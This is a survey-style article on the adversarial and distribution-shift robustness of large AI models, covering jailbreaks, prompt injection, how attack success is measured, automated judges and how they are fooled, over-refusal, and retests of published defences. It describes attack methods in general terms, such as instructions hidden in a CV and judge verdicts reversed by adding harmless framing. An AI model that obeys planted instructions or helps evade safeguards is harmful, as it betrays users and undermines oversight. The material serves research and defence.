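# Robustness of large AI models to attack and to distribution shift

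## What it means for a large model to be robust

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when its inputs differ from those it learned from. Inputs can change without anyone trying to make the model fail, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or people start asking a chatbot about a law passed last month. Researchers call this distribution shift. An attacker can also choose inputs to make the model fail, and adversarial robustness is how well the model behaves on those inputs.

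Large AI models, also known as foundation models, are neural networks that developers train on very broad collections of text, images or video and then adapt to many uses. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026), a survey of the field, treats robustness as part of a model's reliability, alongside accuracy and consistency.

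### Three kinds of loss

Developers train a model *f* on examples, each of which pairs an input *x* with a right answer *y*. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong the model's output is. The simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is the error rate. Let *P* stand for the distribution of the training data, meaning which examples occur and how often. Ordinary performance is the expected loss on fresh examples from *P*:

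$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over examples. Shifted performance is the same average over another distribution *Q*, the one the model meets in use:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(x),y)\,]$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the difference between a model's loss on *P* and its loss on *Q* as a separate term due to the change of distribution. Classical statistics limits how far the loss on a sample can stray from the loss on *P*, but it doesn't limit the change in loss from *P* to *Q* unless one assumes something about how the two distributions are related.

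For adversarial performance, each input *x* has a set *B(x)* of altered versions that the attacker may put in its place, and only the worst of them counts:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\big]$$

*B(x)* normally includes the unaltered input, so this loss can never be lower than the ordinary one. There is no such bound between this loss and the loss on *Q*, so a classifier that withstands every tiny change to an image's pixels may still fail on photographs taken in fog.

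The maximum is also hard to compute. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers bound it from both sides. The best attack they can find gives a lower bound on the worst case, and a mathematical proof, where one exists, gives an upper bound. A failed attack does not show that a model is robust, because a better attack may exist.

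### Why an excellent average can hide a terrible worst case

The evidence for this goes back to image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. They found one every time, usually too slight for a person to notice. In one demonstration, the network labelled a row of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after they had been altered this way. The researchers named such altered inputs adversarial examples.

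Szegedy and colleagues compared how chosen changes and random noise affected a model's accuracy on handwritten digits. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits barely legible to people but left accuracy at 51%. The researchers described the failures as rare "pockets" close to ordinary inputs. Random sampling hardly ever lands in one, so a model can have a very low error rate on a test set even when nearly every item in it has a pocket nearby. The pockets of different models also overlap. Digits altered to fool one model produced error rates between 2% and 87% in others, depending on the pair of models.

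Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple arithmetic explanation of adversarial examples. A linear classifier multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. If the weights have average size *m* and an attacker can change each value by up to ε, the attacker can raise the total by ε*mn* by moving every value the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are equal in size, they typically shift the total by only ε*m*√*n*. The attacker's change therefore shifts the total 28 times as far as a random one for a digit image of 784 pixels, and about 388 times as far for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values.

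They tried this on a linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised the error rate to 99%, though people could still read the digits. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Adding random noise during training did little to help the network they tested, which still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples.

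It is still an open question whether linearity fully explains the vulnerability. In *Position*, a critique of the field that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that researchers still do not fully understand why the vulnerability exists, and that even this small, well-defined version of the problem is largely unsolved.

### What changed with language models

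A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter, but there is no word one per cent away from "house". The gradient, the calculation that shows an image attacker which way to push each pixel, therefore loses most of its value against text. Programs using little computation found more damaging inputs for image classifiers than any person could, but Rando and colleagues note that the strongest attacks on language models often come from human experts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues still judged gradient-based attacks on text unreliable in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Schwinn and colleagues point out that an image attacker with no limits should always succeed, since he can swap in a different picture, so if a defence survived such an attacker, the test was faulty. Testers of language models have lost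 this check, because even an unlimited automatic attack may be too weak to succeed.

The set of allowed changes is also no longer limited. Image researchers typically allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range. They needed some limit because a large enough change can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, and "dog" is then the right answer. A harmful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, counts as a failure whatever the input was. *B(x)* then becomes the set of all possible texts for every *x*, so the average in the formula drops out, leaving a single maximum over all possible texts. Some inputs still seem not to count, since a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has learned nothing. Researchers have no common standard for which inputs to exclude.

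Finally, measuring robustness requires deciding what counts as a failure. This is harder for answers than for labels, which are either right or wrong, because people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and non-experts often cannot tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless, so the attack success rate (the share of attacks that succeed) depends partly on who or what judges the answers.

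Robustness is arguably an easier problem for language models than for image classifiers, because a classifier must give the right label in every context, while a language model need only avoid producing certain things. Rando and colleagues argue in reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent, which makes it hard to define what the model must never produce, let alone test for it. They want research to return to smaller problems with clear limits, as do Schwinn and colleagues. That would make progress measurable, though a model that passed such a test would have met only a minimum condition for safety in use.

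### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Most work on attacks against language models studies jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get help that the developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a file, which the model reads while working for the user and then follows. Nasr and colleagues make the same distinction and add that jailbreaks mostly aim at content that is dangerous to the public, while prompt injections aim to harm particular people, for instance by leaking their private data or sending emails in their name.

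Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the name prompt injection, complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. His definition, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, depends on an application combining a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted input. It can therefore also cover a user who subverts an application by typing into it. The narrower usage, in which the attacker is a third party, makes clear whom a defence should protect.

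The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV instructing screening software to approve the application. The software may follow the instruction instead of treating it as part of the document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes this weakness to the lack of any built-in separation between instructions and data in a language model. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone enters database commands through a form field, and programmers can stop it by keeping commands and data apart. The NCSC prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers.

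### Threat models and levels of access

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD's catalogue entry on the taxonomy, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), notes that it also covers the stage of a model's life at which the attack takes place. The stage matters because a defence against an attacker who poisons the training data may do nothing against one who writes inputs for a finished model, and vice versa.

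For finished models, Nasr and colleagues use three levels of access:

- **Weights.** The attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and can watch its internal activity and compute gradients. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in this position. Researchers call it white-box access.
- **Output scores.** The attacker can send any input and sees the probability the model gives to each possible next token, but nothing of its inner workings.
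- **Output text only.** The attacker sees the finished answer, as a person at a chat window does.

Schwinn and colleagues add a no-box attacker, who cannot query the target model at all. This attacker can still prepare adversarial examples on a substitute model, because such examples carry over between models.

Researchers often test with more access than a real attacker would have, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. They disagree more about how much computing power to allow. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they do not consider a day of computation on a cluster of processors a real barrier. Schwinn and colleagues want the threat model to include the computing power an attack requires, since this brings the test closer to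 real attacks. A company needs that information to estimate how many attackers it will stop, but a test with ample computing power is more useful when a single successful attack could be a catastrophe.

Access to the weights matters more for a language model than it did for an image classifier. A threat model that let the attacker retrain an image classifier would have been pointless, since he could simply make it inaccurate. But someone who wants harmful help from a language model gains a great deal by retraining it to stop refusing, and does not mind if it gets worse at other things.

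### Shift without an attacker

Distribution shift has its own types, according to which part of the relation between inputs and answers stays the same.

In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. A bird-identification app trained on summer photographs is used in grey light and snow, but the correct label for a robin is the same. In *label shift*, some answers become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. A symptom checker trained on summer records underestimates the chance of flu during flu season, because flu causes the same fever and cough but many more of the people with those symptoms now have it. In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. After a new budget changes the tax rules, a tax assistant that gives last year's answer to the same question is wrong.

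Zhao warns that these names describe a shift but do not guarantee that any remedy will work, which depends on whether the part assumed to be stable really is. In one of his examples, a model relies on a shortcut that is not stable. Each input carries a real cue and a shortcut, such as the grass in most pictures of cows, and the shortcut agrees with the right answer in 95% of the training data. A model that uses only the shortcut has an error rate of 5% on that data. Where the shortcut agrees with the right answer only 10% of the time, the same model has an error rate of 90%.

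More training data of the same kind cannot rule this out. If a type of input never occurs in training, two possible worlds could produce identical training data but require opposite answers for that input. Any learner gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them.

Robustness to distribution shift is harder to judge in large models, because their training data mixes so many sources that few inputs are wholly new to them. Developers usually do not disclose the mixture, so outsiders cannot tell which conditions it covers, and a model may look robust only because the test resembles something in its training data. The same problem affects effective robustness, which measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

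### The model and the system around it

People seldom use a model on its own. A commercial chatbot or assistant adds filters on inputs and outputs, limits on which tools the model may use, and sometimes a person who must approve its actions. The whole system can be much more or less robust than the model inside it. For example, the model in an email assistant may follow a planted instruction every time and still do no harm if the surrounding software sends nothing until the user confirms.

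Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises reducing the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a fix inside the model. The NCSC says a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have clearly protected users from harmful content, but they object that companies keep many of the layers secret and change them without notice, so outsiders cannot repeat a test or tell which part of the system stopped an attack. Someone who downloads a model's weights also does not get the filters or other layers, so an attack success rate measured on a company's chat product does not apply to the weights alone.

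## How resistance to attack is measured

Studies of attacks on language models mostly report an attack success rate. Testers take a set of harmful requests, attack the model with each one and count how many got a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because the figure usually counts requests rather than attacks. If a tester tries one request fifty times and the model gives a harmful answer once, that request counts as a success.

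The attack success rate depends on which requests the testers chose, how many times they tried each one, what resources they used on each attempt, and who judged whether an answer was harmful. Testers who make different choices can report very different rates for the same model.

### The requests

Most testers take their requests from public test sets. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes StrongREJECT (313 requests in six categories of misuse), SORRY-Bench (440 requests in 44 narrower categories) and JailbreakBench (100 requests). According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated scoring, HarmBench has 400 requests. It also includes a classifier for scoring the answers. Tests of prompt injection use tasks instead of requests. One example is AgentDojo, a set of simulated assistants with tools.

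Some requests in such a set are harmless. Chouldechova's team looked at 160 requests from an earlier evaluation that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activity, they found that OpenAI's policy clearly forbade the model to answer one and clearly allowed it to answer two, while the other seven were borderline. The earlier evaluation had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models. Those rates are weak evidence of political misuse if the policy allowed many of the answers.

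A test that finds no harmful answers is stronger evidence of safety when it uses more requests. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests of some kind, 299 independent requests would produce no harmful answers less than 5% of the time (0.99^299 is just under 0.05), so finding none is good evidence against a rate of 1%. But if the rate were 0.1%, the 520 requests in the older test set AdvBench would produce no harmful answers 59% of the time, assuming they were also independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes from similar calculations that current test sets are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

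### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose request fails can send it again, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the next answer may differ. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that one attempt on request *i* succeeds. If attempts are independent, the expected share of *K* requests that succeed at least once in *N* attempts is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,1-(1-p_i)^N\,\big]$$

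The success rate for a single attempt is the average of the success probabilities across requests, and very different sets of probabilities can have the same average. Suppose that in one system every attempt on every request independently succeeds with probability 1%, while in another 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish the two systems, because the expected success rate is 1% for both. Within 100 attempts, a given request to the first system succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, while the success rate for the second system is still 1%.

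| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 5% on a fifth of requests, none on the rest | 1% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% on one request in a hundred, none on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The system in the top row would stop most casual users but not a program that keeps trying. The system in the bottom row fails immediately for anyone who happens to send a request that gets past it, but repeated attempts don't help an attacker.

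Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied where real models lie between these extremes. They assumed that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under this assumption, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α). The more requests have a probability close to zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly the success rate rises.

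Feng's team tried three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 159 HarmBench requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack model on a single attempt, but better when both had 15 attempts. From 100 attempts per request, the team could predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts to within 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula above, was off by 12 points. It assigns a probability of zero to every request for which all 100 attempts failed, although some of those would succeed on a later attempt, such as the 300th.

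Published comparisons often use success rates measured over different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 for its own attack and 31% for an established one. The rate for the new attack was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while the rate for the established attack was based on one answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

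They also sent plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness of its answers turned up, and the success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so these rates are out of date, but any new attack should still beat sending the plain request equally often.

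### What an attack costs

If a tester allows ten attempts per request, the attack success rate is 100% both for a model that always complies on the first attempt and for one that always complies on the tenth. Attempts also differ in how much computation they take. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the attacker's effort in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*PL* of them to process *L* tokens. One step of a gradient-based attack takes more than a hundred passes through the target model, while a template-based attack, which puts the request into a ready-made form, takes one. The researchers plot the share of successful requests against the average computation used per request, and find the amount of computation at which the share reaches 50%.

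Measuring the computation an attack needs can reveal differences that a success rate leaves out. Within ten queries, the template-based attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, and on 94% of requests to the largest, with 7 billion. To reach 50% success, the same attack needed 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model, but the gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much. Safety training on another model, Qwen3-4B, slightly increased the computation needed for the template-based attack, but the gradient-based attack then reached 50% within ten queries, which it had not done on the original model.

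The study covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, three attacks that do not adapt to a defence, and one automated judge. The paper's running times imply that even the gradient-based attack takes only one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor, so none of these differences would stop a determined attacker. The paper's absolute totals appear to leave out the judge, because by its own formula one pass through the judge takes about 30 trillion operations, which is more than some of those totals.

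For attacks that depend on human skill, computation is a poor measure, so testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute count the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The count depends on who the experts are, what they know about the defence and when they give up. It also covers only the first discovery, and once someone publishes the method, the next attacker may need only minutes.

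Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries, which makes campaigns of different lengths comparable. However, testers who send many careless queries will lower this rate without making the system safer, and the rate does not show whether a vulnerability works for only one request or across a whole domain.

### Whether the answer is any use

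*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) describes StrongREJECT's finding that many jailbreaks with high success rates were "empty", meaning that the model did not refuse but said little of substance. StrongREJECT therefore includes an automatic grader that follows a rubric, and a later version of the grader scores each answer from 0 to 1.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy on questions with known answers. In one experiment, the researchers instructed Llama 3.1 70B (2024) to refuse mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to get solutions anyway. On the hardest problems, one automated attack cut the model's accuracy by more than 80% and two others by more than 40%. The loss did not grow consistently with difficulty.

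Graders of dangerous answers seldom have an answer key, so a high rubric score shows that an answer looks specific and complete, not that its instructions work. An average score can also mislead, because one usable answer and nine useless ones may average the same as ten vague ones, though only the first set contains a dangerous answer.

### Errors of automated judges

An automated judge is either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model with grading instructions. Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. On average, the judge will report a success rate of

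$$m = t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

If 1% of answers are harmful and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, the measured attack success rate will be 5.9%, and about five in six of the recorded successes will be false. The error grows with repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it will record a success on about 63% of requests within 100 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

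The same judge can also make one model look safer than another when both are equally harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it puts the rate of harmful answers at 46% for one and 60% for the other.

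Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. HarmBench's classifier found 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three small general models were mostly right when they flagged an answer but found only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful ones. Gao did not tune the small models' instructions or test the large commercial models that many studies use, so other general models may do better.

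*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results, partly for the same HarmBench classifier. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models, kept only the answers that one automatic judge flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of these harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing.

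Gao measured an accuracy of 90% for the HarmBench classifier. The difference from the result in *A Coin Flip for Safety* probably comes mostly from the choice of answers. Gao used the set that HarmBench's creators had built to validate the classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out every answer that its first judge labeled safe, which removed most of the easy cases, so its result applies to disputed answers.

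False alarms, which are harmless answers that the judge flags as harmful, matter most for attacks with many attempts. In one comparison, an attack that can draw up to 10,000 answers per request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Feng and colleagues extrapolated the same kind of attack to 1,000 attempts. Their method predicts what the judge will flag, whether or not it is harmful.

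Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. Solving the formula above for *a* corrects both errors if the tester has measured *t* and *f* on the same kind of answers.

Testers also have to decide whether they would rather miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six candidate judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 answers and gave priority to avoiding false alarms, even if that lowered the measured success rate of every attack. This is a cautious choice when testing a claim that an attack works, but it favours claims that a defence works.

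### Attacks on judges, and committees of judges

An attacker, or a researcher who wants a strong result, can also manipulate the judge. Gao added harmless framing to answers that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the general models' verdicts, although two of the figures in that range come from only 16 and 47 answers. It reversed only 3% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, but an attack that used the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), a wider comparison of attacks on judges, found no defence that was best for robustness, ordinary performance and cost at once.

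One way to make model judges harder to attack is to have several decide by majority. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports testing this defence against an attack that uses up to 1,000 queries to search for text that changes a judge's verdict. An attack counted as successful if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its choice between two answers. Against a single judge, Gemma-3-4B, it succeeded in 73.8% of 200 trials. Against committees of three, five and seven different models, it succeeded in 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%, with margins of error of 6 to 7 percentage points.

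Gemma-3-4B was the weakest of the five single judges in the thesis. The attack succeeded against the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, in 42.9% of trials, so a committee of three was hardly better than one good judge. A committee of seven was clearly better, but it needs about seven times as much computation as a single judge. All of these judges rated the quality of answers, not their harmfulness, and several of the models are now old.

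The reason the committees helped is also uncertain. By a classical theorem, a majority of independent judges is more reliable than a single judge if each is right more than half the time. Under attack, Gemma-3-4B was right only about 26% of the time, so a majority of three independent judges like it would be right only 17% of the time. Maloyan suggests instead that an attack tailored to one model only partly carries over to models of other families. If so, an attacker who optimises against the whole committee may recover much of the attack's lost effectiveness.

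A committee of judges also cannot correct mistakes that all its members make. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of requests but were consistently wrong. Even their average score had no clear correlation with human ratings.

### False refusals and lost capability

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Many safeguards have a threshold that the developer can adjust, and a stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A developer can therefore lower the attack success rate by making the system less useful to ordinary users, so a report should also give how often the system refuses harmless requests and how well it performs on ordinary tasks, measured on the same system at the same settings.

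Ordinary benchmarks contain few requests that an overly strict safeguard would wrongly block, so researchers built test sets such as XSTest, OR-Bench and FalseReject from harmless requests that sound dangerous, like how to kill a frozen computer program. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences refused less than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on average. On XSTest, their refusal rates were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's.

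A defence can also make a model answer far fewer harmless requests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for a defence that cut the average success rate of six attacks on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 72% to 30%. A general capability score fell only slightly, from 58.5 to 57.0, though a conversation score fell from 6 to 5.

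The trade-off is not fixed, however. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained four families of models on safety examples that explained why a request was harmful but left out the refusal sentence. The models refused fewer harmless requests, and their compliance with harmful requests did not consistently increase on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and two other test sets.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the usual test sets for measuring false refusal rates score each request separately, so they cannot show whether rewording a harmless request will make a model refuse it.

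### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the rates must estimate the same quantity, so the studies must use the same kinds of harmful request, attackers with comparable access and effort, and the same rule for counting a success. Second, the requests and the judge must measure that quantity accurately. The group argues that published comparisons often fail these conditions, and that few studies record enough detail for researchers to correct the figures afterwards.

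Studies that share a test set can still measure attacks differently. Of HarmBench's 400 requests, *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 100, Feng's team 159 and Ehghaghi's team 200. The studies also used different judges. When Feng's team scored the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B with two judges, they got 97.6% with one and 88.0% with the other.

A very strong attack may also be a poor basis for comparing models. Kaur shows that an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 85% of the time against safe ones hardly distinguishes between them.

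Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the same attacks on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with the same judge and budgets, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. However, a judge that misclassifies one model's responses because of their style would probably do so on both test sets.

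### What a robustness figure must state

A reader can interpret a robustness figure only if the testers state the following, several items of which Chouldechova's team and Gao recommend:

- the threat model, and whether the attack was adapted to the defence, which decided the outcome when Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences;
- which model version, filters and settings the testers attacked;
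- where the requests came from, how many there were, and why answering them would be harmful;
- how many attempts each request got, what counted as a success, and how often the plain request succeeded with the same number of attempts;
- how much computation, how many queries and how many hours of expert work the attack took, including preparation;
- who or what judged the answers, and how often the judge was wrong on human-labelled answers from the same model and attack;
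- how useful the harmful answers were, and how the testers checked this;
- how many harmless requests the same system refused, and how well it did on ordinary tasks;
- the margin of error or, if no attack succeeded, the highest success rate that the test could easily have missed.

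## What happened when published defences were attacked again

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and many report that it stops nearly every attack they try. Other researchers have several times taken a group of these defences and designed attacks against each one. Most of the defences failed, first in image classifiers and later in language models.

### The precedent in image classifiers

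*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's papers at a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Its attacks broke six completely and one partly, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh.

All seven defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without getting rid of the adversarial examples. Some added a step that has no gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the image first. Others changed the image or the network at random, so the gradient was different each time. Still others used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. Standard attacks failed, and the designers mistook this for robustness. When Athalye's team recovered a usable gradient, they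 found that the adversarial examples were still there.

They also listed warning signs that a test has gone wrong in this way. For example, an attacker who sees only the model's outputs does better than one who has the weights, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based search misses.

The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated as it learns. The stronger one still classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack, and Athalye's team found nothing that contradicted its designers' claims.

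Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any designers of defences tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr's team still circumvented all thirteen recent defences it examined. In most cases, the defended model was no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

Hidden gradients explained only some of these failures. One defence hid the gradient on purpose, by keeping only the largest values in each layer so that tiny changes to the image made the output jump. Some designers had reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others used an attack that maximised a quantity that didn't correspond to success, so it could have failed even if it had found the maximum. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their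 attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot the lesson of these earlier results when they moved on to language models. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They published their findings in October 2025 and presented them at USENIX Security in 2026. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

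The team used four kinds of attack:

- A gradient-based attack, which they used against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model attacks the defended system, receives a score for each attempt and is trained on the scores. It had read the methods section of the defence's paper and made 32 series of five attempts on each test case.
- An automated search, in which a language model proposes attacks and revises the most promising ones, using up to 800 queries per case.
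- A contest with more than 500 human participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. They checked the successful attacks by hand so that an automated judge's errors would not inflate the results.

### Defences that change the prompt

The simplest defences change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tried three versions, each with a warning not to obey anything in the document. The first puts special symbols at the start and end of the document, the second puts a marker between all the words, and the third encodes the whole text in a form that a capable model can still read. The 1,000 test documents contained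 variations of one simple injected command. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, putting markers between the words cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3% when the task was to summarise the document, and encoding cut it to zero.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the request is the last thing the model reads. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a prompt that a program has optimised to block a set of known attacks.

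Nasr's team tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, the set of simulated assistants with tools. AgentDojo's own static attack succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the automated search succeeded in more than 95% on most models. However, the 1% comes from using Spotlighting on a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only lowered the static attack's success rate from 30% to 28%. The contest participants found 265 successful injections against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful requests and the gradient-based attack on 96%.

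The results for Spotlighting may not apply to all its versions. Nasr and colleagues describe the version that puts symbols around a block of text. Hines and colleagues had already advised against this version, partly because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert his own. The other versions may also have weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one that inserts a marker every eight characters. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, and the researchers expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages.

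### Defences that retrain the model

Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, changes the model's internal activity when it produces harmful text. Let *r*₀(*x*) be the original model's activity on a text *x*, and *r*(*x*) the retrained model's. For a harmful text *h* and a harmless text *b*, the training minimises

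$$L = c_1\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(r_0(h),\,r(h))\big) + c_2\,\lVert r_0(b)-r(b)\rVert$$

The first term pushes the model's activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction, so that the model can no longer continue the text sensibly. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to what they were. The weights *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the balance between the two terms, and this balance shifts towards the second as training goes on.

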